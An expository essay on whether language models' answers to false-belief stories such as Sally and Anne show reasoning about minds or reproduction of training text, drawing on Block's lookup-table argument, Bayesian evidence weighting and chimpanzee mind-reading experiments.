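# Can a Language Model's Answers Show Whether It Reasons About Minds or Reproduces What People Say?

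## What the question asks and how the tests work

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. Some authors use the term only for attributions made with a causal model of how minds work. Psychologists have tested children for it since the early 1980s, mostly with short stories about a character who is mistaken about something. Researchers now give the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models often answer as an adult would. A model may do this by keeping track of what the character believes and wants to work out what the character will do. Or it may reproduce what people say about such stories in the vast amount of text it learned from.

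Most of the evidence comes from elicitation-based tests, in which a researcher prompts the system and scores only its output, such as an answer, a choice, a word probability or an explanation. How well these tests can distinguish reasoning about minds from reproducing what people say depends on exactly how each is defined.

In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used two dolls, Sally and Anne, to act out what has become the standard story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally then comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where the marble really is and where Sally will look for it.

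The right answers are that the marble is in the box and that Sally will look for it in the basket. The question about the marble checks that the child has followed the events. The question about Sally tests whether the child takes her belief into account, because a child who only reports where the marble is will answer "box". If a child knows that the marble is in the box and still answers "basket", psychologists infer that the child has attributed a false belief to Sally. They call stories of this design false-belief tasks. Leslie (2000) points out that the prediction depends on both Sally's belief about where the marble is and her desire to have it.

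Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published an earlier version in 1983, about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that in the 1983 study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. A language model's training data very likely includes the published answer, which a five-year-old who starts to pass has presumably not read.

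### What counts as a language model's answer

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that are set automatically during training. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the procedure in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments; one common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in text gathered largely from the internet, and adjusts the model's numbers to improve its predictions. To produce a sentence, the software uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After this initial training, developers train the model further to follow instructions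 and to give the kind of response that human raters preferred. Some models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

A model's "answer" can mean the text it generates or the option it rates most probable. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used probabilities. They gave each model a story that stopped just before the last word, as in "X thinks the book is in the ...", and counted whichever of the story's two locations the model rated more probable as its answer. This method works on models that haven't been trained to answer questions. It also always produces an answer, even when the model would have named neither location if it had written freely.

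The two measures can disagree. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) discuss a study by Hu and Frank, who asked models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, and separately compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed better grammar than the explicit judgements did. A report that a model "got the question wrong" should therefore specify which kind of answer the researcher scored.

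### Mental models, and three claims about "having" theory of mind

A mental model here is an internal structure that represents what someone believes and wants, and that the system uses to predict or explain what that person does. For Sally, the structure would represent that she wants the marble and believes it is in the basket, separately from the fact that it is in the box, and the system would use this structure to produce the answer "basket". The system must use the structure as well as contain it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers may be able to decode information from a network even if the network never uses it.

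Psychologists also use "mental model" more broadly. In 1943, Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads and can use it to try out alternatives before they act. A rat's map of a maze would qualify, though it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. A language model could likewise keep an accurate model of where the marble is without having a model of Sally.

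The competing account, answer reproduction, is that the system gives the answers people give by relying on recall, story templates or verbal cues, without representing anyone's mental state.

Much of the dispute is over what it means to say that a language model "has" theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) find in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that this claim may mean any of three things.

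1. The model gives the same outputs as people for the same inputs. A person observes some actions A and attributes a mental state M; the model, given A, attributes M′; and M = M′. This is behaviour matching.
2. The model also gets there by the same kind of computation. If f is the function that takes a person from A to M, and f′ is the model's function, then f = f′. This is computation matching.
3. The shared computation is, in addition, theory-like. It contains an account of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and it runs that account backwards to infer the mental states that most probably lay behind an observed action.

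Sally wants the marble and believes it is in the basket, so the theory, used forwards, predicts that she will walk to the basket. Used backwards, it lets an onlooker who sees her walk past the box and reach into the basket infer that she thinks the marble is there.

The claims are nested, so evidence for theory-like computation also supports every claim above it in the list, but matching outputs don't establish any claim further down. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with multiplication. One can ask whether a language model gives the same products as people do, or whether it has learned the procedure people use to multiply. A system that looks up each product in a stored table would meet the first standard but not the second. They concede that people sometimes rely on a memorised table too. If someone adds the correct product to the system's table after every mistake, the system can appear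 to learn because its score rises from test to test, but it is still looking up products.

Their other illustration is the mirror test. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and counts as recognising itself if it touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself. Nor would it make the test useless for children, who have no such rule built in. The meaning of a pass depends on what else could produce one in the kind of system being tested.

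Hu and colleagues use the distinction to explain why the literature looks contradictory. Most studies with positive verdicts compared outputs. Most with negative verdicts altered the stories to test whether the computation was like ours, so both sets of findings can be correct.

Psychologists disagree about whether people use a theory-like computation. Some think we simulate, imagining ourselves in Sally's place and seeing what we would do, while others think we often go straight from visible cues to attributing a mental state. A language model could therefore match human computation exactly without doing anything theory-like.

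None of the three claims is exactly the claim that a language model uses a mental model. To use one, a language model must do more than match people's outputs, but it need not match their computations. A network could represent Sally's belief and desire and predict her search from them by steps that no human brain takes. Hu and colleagues would like evaluations to target the computations people use, which is reasonable if the goal is to understand people. Distinguishing a mental model from answer reproduction doesn't require showing that the network works the way people do.

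### Rival explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a language model reads the story and answers "the basket". At least five explanations fit this answer. The list starts with the one that attributes the least ability to the model.

1. *Recall of the item.* The story and its answer stood in the training text, and the model repeats the answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, note that false-belief stories are common in training text. Recall on its own gives no help with a story that is really new.

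2. *A learned story template.* The model has picked up the shape of the plot: someone puts a thing down and leaves, someone else moves it, and the answer is the first place. New names and new objects make no difference to a template. A plot that keeps the shape and breaks the logic should defeat it, for example one in which Sally watches Anne through the window.

3. *Verbal cues.* Something in the wording tips the balance. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on 192 versions of such stories and found that the word "thinks" in the final sentence helped the models when the character's belief was false and hurt them when it was true. Their proposed reason is that speakers tend to use "thinks" when they doubt what the person thinks or know it to be wrong, so that the word by itself points away from the object's real location. They add that this does not rule out reasoning about beliefs,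 since the cue may help or hinder such reasoning. Content can act as a cue too. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might answer "kitchen" just because that is where forks usually are.

4. *General-purpose tracking.* The model registers that a stored version of the world has gone out of date, and retrieves the stored version, whatever happens to store it. Deborah Zaitchik devised a test in 1990 that calls for this and involves no mind. As The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* recounts, Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne then moves the ball, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. Sahin and colleagues looked inside an openly available model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found that much the same components contribute to its answers about outdated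 beliefs, outdated photographs and copied variables in computer code. They favour general-purpose tracking over recall and over machinery special to beliefs, and say that their results do not exclude either.

5. *A causal model of mental states.* The model represents that Sally wants the marble and believes it to be in the basket, and that the two together will send her there. Its prediction should then change in the right way when either of them changes: if a friend tells her about the box, say, or if she has lost interest in the marble and come back for her coat. The workings may resemble ours or not.

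More than one explanation on the list can be true at once. A model may answer the Sally and Anne story from memory and a new story by applying a template. People and models may also get equal scores in different ways. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that human theory of mind may rest on simulation or on causal models that generalise flexibly, and that a language model could do about as well by memorising patterns in its training text and interpolating between them.

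The distinction between general-purpose tracking and a causal model of minds is the hardest to draw. A mechanism that links "the marble is in the basket" to Sally and predicts her search from it does represent one of her beliefs, but not what she wants. It doesn't need to in the standard story, because the question of where Sally will look for her marble already supplies the desire. Leslie is right that predicting her behaviour requires both a belief and a desire, but the child or model taking the test has to work out only the belief. Stories that vary both would better distinguish the two explanations.

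*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) takes a strict view of lists like this one. It borrows its standard from clinical neuropsychology, where a low score on a memory test can come from poor memory, bad concentration on the day or a patient who is not trying. Neuropsychologists use separate indicators to determine the cause before they interpret the score. By the paper's criterion, a score counts as evidence of an ability only after every other explanation has been ruled out by its own indicator. This is a good rule for designing a study but too strict for interpreting one, because a result can favour one explanation over another without ruling any out, and researchers can calculate by how much.

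### Competence, performance and process

Millière and Rathkopf define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour comes to the standard of success on a task, and *competence* as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. *Process* is the series of steps the system takes to reach its answer on a given occasion.

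A system can be competent without using the process humans use. Millière and Rathkopf consider a network that has learned a general method of addition different from ours. They hold that this network can add but that a giant table of memorised sums cannot, because the table has no answer for a sum it does not contain. They judge competence by how general and flexible the computation is, and they call the habit of also demanding human likeness "mechanistic chauvinism". The same reasoning supports allowing that a language model could have a causal model of minds that works differently from ours.

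They also complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in one direction only, doubting good scores but treating bad scores as proof that the ability is missing. A model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In one of their examples, an experimental network had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because the *something* were too big. The network, which refines its internal state in repeated steps, answered "jars" when it had only a few steps and "glow sticks" when it had more. Its early failure came from a limit on computation. The test format can also cause a model to fail. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model without instruction training may be unable to reply in the form a false-belief test requires, but may still give the correct location the higher probability.

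If every failure can be blamed on circumstances, nothing could ever show that a model lacks an ability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that many cognitive scientists doubt there is an absolute gap between competence and performance even in people. A claim that circumstances caused a failure has to be testable. If it is true, the model should answer correctly when given more steps or a plainer question.

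### How far a result should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. In its odds form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, puts it, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the rival. For a language model that has passed a test:

new odds = old odds × (probability of a pass with a mental model ÷ probability of a pass without one)

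In this example with invented numbers, a reader starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that a certain language model uses a mental model. A system with a mental model would pass either of two tests with probability 0.95. The first test is the Sally and Anne story word for word, which a system without a mental model would pass with probability 0.90. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a pass raises the reader's estimate from 20% to 21%. A system without a mental model would pass the second test with probability 0.10. The ratio is then 9.5, so a pass raises the estimate from 20% to 70%.

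The score is identical in the two cases. All the difference lies in how well the rivals would have done.

Asking more questions of the weak kind adds evidence slowly. It would take 42 independent passes at a ratio of 1.06 to equal one pass at 9.5, and the items in a benchmark are seldom independent. If the model passes the first item by using a story template, it will pass the next forty items of the same form in the same way, and those passes add almost no evidence.

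"Without a mental model" covers several explanations, and a change to the test usually makes a pass less likely under only some of them. Suppose the reader divides the probability of "without a mental model" equally between recall and a story template, and the researcher writes a new story with the old plot. A model that relies on recall now passes with probability 0.10, while one that uses the template still passes with probability 0.95. The average probability of a pass without a mental model is therefore 0.525 and the likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so a pass raises the reader's probability of a mental model from 20% to 31%. Nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the template, so the researcher can change the plot next.

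The same arithmetic applies to failures. On the word-for-word story, a system with a mental model fails with probability 0.05 and one without it with probability 0.10. A failure therefore halves the odds that the system has a mental model, a much larger change than a pass produces. This gives some support to Ullman (2023), who argues in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that evaluators should start from a sceptical hypothesis and let outlying failures outweigh average success rates. But the effect depends on failures being rare in a competent system. If an awkward prompt makes either kind of system fail three in ten of the runs it would otherwise pass, the failure probabilities become 0.335 and 0.37, a ratio of about 0.9. A failure is then very weak evidence, which is the substance of Millière and Rathkopf's complaint.

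Ullman starts with sceptical old odds, and readers may reasonably start with different ones. They can still agree on the likelihood ratio, which is the part that a better test can change. But if a rival would give the same answers as a mental model to every possible question, as a large enough lookup table might, the ratio is 1 on every test of answers, and passing more of them will not change the odds.

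## Whether identical answers could hide different processes

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) used the example of a lookup table that gives the right answer to every question. He argued that two systems could answer everything equally well even if only one of them thinks. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, is just a capacity to behave in a certain way. If he is right, even a perfect record on false-belief stories does not show how a system produced its answers.

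### Block's machine

Block starts from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block thinks the test makes intelligence depend too much on the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

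Block therefore removes the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone has defined a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. On the resulting definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He refers to a capacity because an intelligent being may be paralysed or may choose to play dumb. Since the definition covers any sequence of remarks, an intelligent being must be able to answer sensibly even questions that nobody ever asks.

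He then describes a machine that meets the definition.

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type within an hour. There are very many, but the number is finite.
2. Keep the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. A large team of programmers could in principle pick them out, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply.
3. Store these strings on tape. When the tester types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the tester then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

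This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, or for longer with a longer tape, but it only matches strings. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. In his view, which he calls psychologism, being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, because the kind of processing behind the replies also matters.

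The same machine would pass any false-belief test that fits into an hour. Given the story of Sally and Anne, it would answer "basket", but it would only be reproducing an answer that a programmer put on the tape after using a mental model to work out what Sally believes.

The argument shows that one kind of process, simple matching over an enormous memory, does not amount to intelligence, which is less than people sometimes take from it. It leaves open whether other nonhuman processes do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, but whose psychology turns out to work differently. They might, for instance, draw inferences directly from English sentences, where we first translate them into a more logical code. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. The argument also concerns only what is possible, not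 how often good answers actually come from a table.

### Replies to Block

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of faults in its linguistic behaviour, not because of how it processes information. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism, and that there may be "chaos inside" as far as psychology is concerned.

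For this to work, the machine's behaviour has to differ from a thinker's somewhere. Its replies are sensible by construction for the first hour, so the obvious place to look for a difference is the sixty-first minute, when the tape runs out. Block could lengthen the tape, but it would still run out eventually. He answers this kind of objection by saying that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. A person who dies in the sixty-first minute was still thinking in the fifty-ninth. If the machine's silence counts against its earlier replies and the person's does not, that is because the machine's silence reveals a stored list. The silence is then evidence about the process, which is what Block says matters.

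A behaviourist could instead object that the machine's words are not its own, like a recording's. Block addresses this too, by imagining that the same machine came into being by cosmic accident, so that nobody composed its replies. He holds that it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Someone who denies that the machine thinks only because its words are borrowed would have to say that the accidental machine thinks and the identical hand-made one does not. On either reading the reply fails as a refutation, though it is right that, in practice, a long enough conversation would expose any real table.

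McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether a table-lookup program lacks intelligence. If cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, software could automatically convert that program into a table. McDermott regards such a table as an "optimized" version of the program, and argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the program should also attribute them to the table as a whole.

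Even if that is right about intelligence, a mental model is more specific. The original program could store once that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and use this to work out where she will look, what she will tell a friend and whether an empty basket will surprise her. The table gives the same answers without a mental model, because it stores each answer separately, and an engineer could change one without affecting the others.

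### How large the table would have to be

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 × 10,000 two-word strings, and 10,000 multiplied by itself a hundred times gives the number of hundred-word conversations:

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400

The machine needs only one reply to each remark, so the table doesn't have to store every possible conversation, only one for each sequence of words the tester might use. If the tester contributes half of the conversation's hundred words, the table needs 10^200 entries.

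Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimated how much any physical memory could hold. He assumed that every cell of space about 10^-35 metres across, the smallest size at which physics allows storage, holds one bit (a single yes or no). The part of the universe that could affect any given place then holds fewer than 10^200 bits. A stricter limit from quantum gravity research, based on surface area instead of volume, reduces this to about 10^120. The smaller table would still need 10^80 times as many entries as the universe has bits.

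Most strings of words are gibberish, so the table could leave them out. Shieber allows for this by counting about five bits of information per word of ordinary English. A hundred words from the tester then carry 500 bits, which corresponds to 2^500, or roughly 3 × 10^150, different remarks. That is still far above the stricter limit. Under the looser limit, about 140 words would be enough to expose a memorising machine, and people speak that many in less than a minute.

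A store of this size would also be slow, because a signal needs time to reach the stored reply, and the delay grows with the store. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) accounts for this delay and calculates that no memorising machine could keep up a conversation at speaking speed for much more than 27 seconds, even with information packed as densely as the 2007 estimate allowed. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a store a mile in radius could keep up for less than six seconds, or about nineteen words, which is shorter than the story of Sally and Anne.

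Block replies that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. That is a fair reply against a definition, but it doesn't support the suspicion that an actual language model is such a machine. He does suggest ways to shrink the table, such as restricting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words, but 850^100 is still about 10^293. He also suggests that programmers could add space-saving tricks, and McDermott explains why these would make it a different kind of machine. Suppose the tester types, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the tester might have used. A programmer would rather store the name and insert it later, which merges all these branches into one. The program then holds a piece of information and uses it when needed, so it is no longer the trivial machine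 that Block described.

The size objection applies only if the tester may ask anything. If a benchmark's stories all follow the Sally and Anne plot, with a thousand options for each of the two names, the object and the two containers, there are 10^15 possible stories. A table of answers needs one bit per story, to record whether the answer is the first container or the second. That is 125 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large disk drives. Shieber makes a related point about software demonstrations. If the questioner keeps to topics the program's designers prepared for, an outsider reading the transcript learns nothing about the program's general ability.

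### What a finite system must do instead

A tester can avoid this trap by drawing questions at random from all possible questions. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at a board to find out how much of it is red. If a system can handle less than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it does well on three quarters of a random sample is below 1 in 500 for a sample of 100 conversations, and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Good results on such a sample are therefore strong evidence that the system can also handle conversations nobody has tried.

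A physical system with that ability cannot store a reply for each conversation. It has to compress, so one stored item must serve many answers. Shieber thinks this defeats Block's counterexample. He does not think it proves intelligence, and says some other argument against the test might still succeed.

A system can compress many stories into a simple rule without having a mental model. A story template reduces the benchmark's 10^15 stories to "answer with the first container", which doesn't represent anybody's belief. More varied stories require more than a template. If three characters each have an opinion about which of five rooms holds each of four objects, there are 5^12, or about 244 million, possible combinations of opinions. A system can cover them all with twelve entries that record where each character last saw each object, if it updates them as the story proceeds. These entries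 are much closer to a mental model than a template is. But they contain nothing about what anyone wants, and they may come from the same general-purpose tracking that keeps track of what an outdated photograph shows. Psychologists had already argued over whether chimpanzees might similarly predict others' behavior from visible cues without attributing mental states to them.

If the characters' desires also vary across the stories, the most efficient method is probably to store beliefs and desires separately and combine them to answer each question. But training may not produce that method. A network could instead learn many partial rules that work on most of the stories people write.

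Block also described a compact robot to which the size objection does not apply. The robot's computer holds a complete description of your psychological mechanisms and deduces from it what you would answer. Block thought it arguable that this robot does not think, though Shieber reports that Block later said the claim goes too far. The question about theory of mind is easier to answer. If the computer deduces your answer about Sally from your representation of her belief and her desire, it uses a mental model, whether or not the robot thinks.

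### From Block's machine to language models

Philosophers now call Block's machine "Blockhead", and some use it to frame the debate about language models. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner propose starting from the hypothesis that a language model is a Blockhead and then checking whether the evidence refutes it. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorize the labels of millions of items even when researchers assign those labels at random, leaving no rule to learn. Lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also document long passages of copyrighted text that its models repeated word for word.

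Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can copy in this way but can also blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. Researchers can test for more than copying with controlled experiments on smaller networks. In the SCAN test, a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The researchers leave some combinations of words out of the training data and then test the network on them. Early networks did much worse on these combinations than on the commands they had trained on, but many later networks, some with changes to their design or training data, scored well or perfectly. Because a table of stored answers would have no entry for the new combinations, these later networks were not Blockheads for this task. They might have applied rules to separate symbols or combined continuous quantities in some other way, and Millière and Buckner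 hold that researchers cannot tell which from behaviour alone.

Critics sometimes argue that a language model cannot have some mental capacity because it only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the "Redescription Fallacy". By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers that strike strings. The argument needs evidence that a next-token predictor cannot carry out the computation that the capacity requires.

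Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that looks answers up, because the two can produce identical outputs, and that the evaluation of AI must therefore also study the process. This holds only if the systems agree on every possible input. No lookup table that could exist meets that condition, and new questions would soon expose one. The argument is more convincing for compact alternatives, such as a good set of partial rules, which might agree with a mental model on nearly everything a tester thinks to ask. Konigsberg adds that we seldom face this problem with other people because we know they share our kind of nervous system, our evolutionary history and a childhood like ours. This knowledge helps us infer what they think from what they say, but we don't have it for a language model.

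### How much behaviour fixes about an internal model

Block's case concerns whether there is anything like thought behind the answers. A further difficulty remains even for someone who grants that a system has an internal model of the world, because its behaviour may not determine what the model contains. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer. They make three main assumptions:

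- The agent's choices follow from an internal causal model, which assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each decision, including outcomes in changed circumstances.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where observers watch it.
- The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility, and observers can measure that utility.

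The observers know how often each outcome follows each decision in that environment, but they cannot see the model. They want to predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. Among the two fifths of patients with good blood pressure, B works for everyone and A works for half. Among the rest, each treatment works for a third. Suppose another drug then gives every patient good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

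The observers cannot tell. They have seen how the three fifths fare while their blood pressure is poor, but not how the AI expects them to fare once the drug has improved it. These patients may differ from the rest in fitness or habits, so the AI might not expect them to respond as the rest do. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the observations exactly. In one, B would now work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, so an AI with that model would prescribe B. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so the AI would prescribe A.

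Behaviour still narrows the range. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure. B succeeds for all of them and A for half, which adds 40 percentage points to B's overall success rate and 20 to A's. The outcomes for the other 60% are unknown. If B fails for all of them and A works for all of them, B's overall rate is 40% and A's is 80%. If the reverse is true, B's is 100% and A's is 20%. The advantage the AI expects from B must therefore lie between −40 and +80 percentage points. Without any observations, it could have been anywhere from −100 to +100.

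The general theorem follows the same reasoning. Observers can rule out a decision exactly when its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. In the example, neither treatment meets this condition. If more than two thirds of the patients had already had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B's worst case would have been better than A's best case, and the observers could have ruled out A. The more common the new circumstances were in the old environment, the more observers can learn from the old behaviour.

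Bellot and colleagues also prove that observations from several environments tighten the bounds. If observers know that something will change but not how, they can't rule anything out. Even without a change of environment, some of the agent's beliefs stay hidden, such as whether it expects that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. A common definition of fairness requires this, and an agent could behave in any way and still consider its decisions fair by that definition. The bounds also become uninformative if the agent pursues a goal with no known relation to the outcomes observers measure.

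These results don't show whether a language model has a mental model, because they assume an internal model from the start. The paper uses "internal model" to mean a mathematical description that tracks behaviour, and doesn't claim that this is how the agent really works. It also isn't obvious that a language model maximises anything when it answers a question about Sally, so the theorem applies to such tests only by analogy.

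The analogy still gives a reason to vary desires as well as beliefs in the stories. A tester who has never asked about a story in which Sally no longer wants her marble is like the observers who have never seen the second drug.

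## The earlier dispute about whether chimpanzees read minds

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Chimpanzees cannot tell us, so researchers have had to judge from what the animals do. Many researchers call attributing mental states to others "mind-reading" and contrast it with "behaviour-reading", which means predicting what others will do from observable cues and regularities alone. Both can lead to the same correct prediction, and researchers still disagree about whether any behavioural experiment can show which one an animal used.

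### Learned cues in the early experiments

*Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes two early experiments in which visible cues could explain the results. In the first (Woodruff and Premack, 1979), a chimpanzee saw food go into one of two containers that were out of its reach. A trainer then came in and searched whichever container the chimpanzee pointed to. Trainers dressed in green shared the food they found, and trainers dressed in white kept it. The chimpanzees learned to point to the food for trainers in green and to the empty container for trainers in white. They may only have learned which container to point to for each colour of clothing, although their behaviour looks like an attempt to give the trainers in white a false belief.

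In 1990 Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tried to remove such cues. One trainer, the Knower, was in the room while food went into one of four cups, and another, the Guesser, came in afterwards. Each then pointed to a cup, and two chimpanzees learned to choose the Knower's. The chimpanzees might have been choosing whoever had been in the room, so the researchers next kept both trainers there and put a bag over the Guesser's head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees still chose the Knower's cup more often, but a later analysis showed that they had chosen at random in the first five. They had probably learned a new cue, the bag, during the test. An animal that understood seeing should have done well from the start, so the first few trials were better evidence than the total.

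### The logical problem

Most comparative psychologists in the 1990s thought that chimpanzees do not know what others see. Many changed their minds after Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published experiments in 2000 and 2001 in which chimpanzees competed for food. A subordinate chimpanzee does not normally take food that a dominant one wants. The researchers put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of an enclosure, with one piece of food that both could see and another that only the subordinate could see. The subordinate strongly preferred the piece that only it could see, as *Vicarious representation* recounts. In a later version, subordinates also seemed bolder when the dominant had not watched the trainer hide the food, or when a new dominant replaced the one that had watched.

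Povinelli and two other sceptics, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn, accept that chimpanzees act as if they understood seeing. They deny that this shows mind-reading. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out their reasoning as a chain:

visible situation → mental state → behaviour

To predict the dominant by mind-reading, the subordinate must know that certain visible situations lead the dominant to see the food, and that seeing food leads the dominant to take it. An animal that knows both links also knows a shortcut:

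visible situation → behaviour

The shortcut gives the same prediction without the step about mental states. Povinelli and Vonk concluded that such results "cannot add a single bit of evidence" specifically for reasoning about mental states. Philosophers call this difficulty the logical problem.

The philosopher Robert Lurz turned it into a three-step procedure that works on any such experiment. Buckner quotes the steps in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, and they apply to the food competition as follows.

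1. State the mind-reading explanation. The subordinate expects the dominant to take a piece of food because the dominant sees it, and dominants tend to take food they see.
2. Find the observable grounds on which the subordinate would attribute the seeing. Here they are an unobstructed straight line from the dominant's eyes to the food.
3. Replace the mental state with those grounds. The subordinate expects the dominant to take the food because such a line exists, and dominants tend to take food at the end of one.

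Both explanations predict that the subordinate chimpanzee will go for the food hidden from the dominant one, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Better barriers or more trials won't change that, because a mind-reader has to start from something observable, and a behaviour-reader can start from the same thing.

Controls can answer some objections to the food competition, but they don't rule out the behaviour-reading explanation. Heyes points out that a dominant chimpanzee that has seen the food will head for it faster, which could frighten the subordinate off. Povinelli's group also had trouble repeating the results, though *Vicarious representation* reports that other researchers later replicated them with sufficient controls.

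Lurz thought a cleverer experiment could escape his own recipe. In his proposal, a subordinate learns that a dominant takes yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. On its own, the subordinate also learns that a transparent red screen makes yellow objects look orange. The researchers then place a yellow banana so that the dominant sees it through the red screen. A subordinate that understands how things look to others should take the banana, because the dominant will mistake it for a fake. A subordinate that follows a simple rule about lines of gaze should leave it, because the dominant has a line of gaze to a yellow banana. But Buckner constructs a longer rule that also predicts the subordinate will take the banana. When the subordinate looks through the screen, it could learn that yellow things behind the screen seem to offer the same opportunities for action as orange things in the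 open. It could then expect the dominant to treat the two alike.

### The goggles test

Heyes had proposed another way out in 1998. An animal first wears two pairs of goggles that look the same from outside except for their colour, one that it can see through and one that it cannot. It then meets somebody who is wearing one of the pairs. If it has never watched anyone else in the goggles, it has no regularity about how wearers behave, and must rely on what it saw or failed to see when it wore them. Povinelli and Vonk accepted that only a mind-reader would pass, according to Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*

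*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) used a barrier instead of goggles to test 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans). Two white fabric barriers looked identical from a distance, but up close an ape could see through only one of them. For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape food and other objects beside and behind one of the barriers, then gave it a short reminder on the day of the test.

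All the apes then watched the same video. In it, an actor sees an ape-like character hide an object under one of two boxes, and then the actor goes behind the barrier. The character moves the object to the second box, then takes it away. The actor comes back and reaches towards the space between the boxes for six seconds while an eye tracker records where the watching ape looks. An ape that has experienced the barrier as opaque should expect the actor to search the first box. An ape that has seen through the barrier should have no such expectation, because the actor would have seen the character take the object away.

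| | Opaque barrier | See-through barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Apes tested | 23 | 24 |
| Apes that looked at either box during the reach | 13 | 17 |
| Looked first at the first box | 7 | 6 |
| Looked first at the second box | 6 | 11 |
| Looking time over the six seconds | Longer at the first box (p = 0.019) | No reliable preference (p = 0.42) |

First looks did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.46), but looking times did. Kano and colleagues scored each ape by subtracting the time it spent looking at the second box from the time it spent looking at the first, then dividing by the total. Scores were higher in the opaque group (p = 0.033, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about three times in a hundred if the barriers had no effect).

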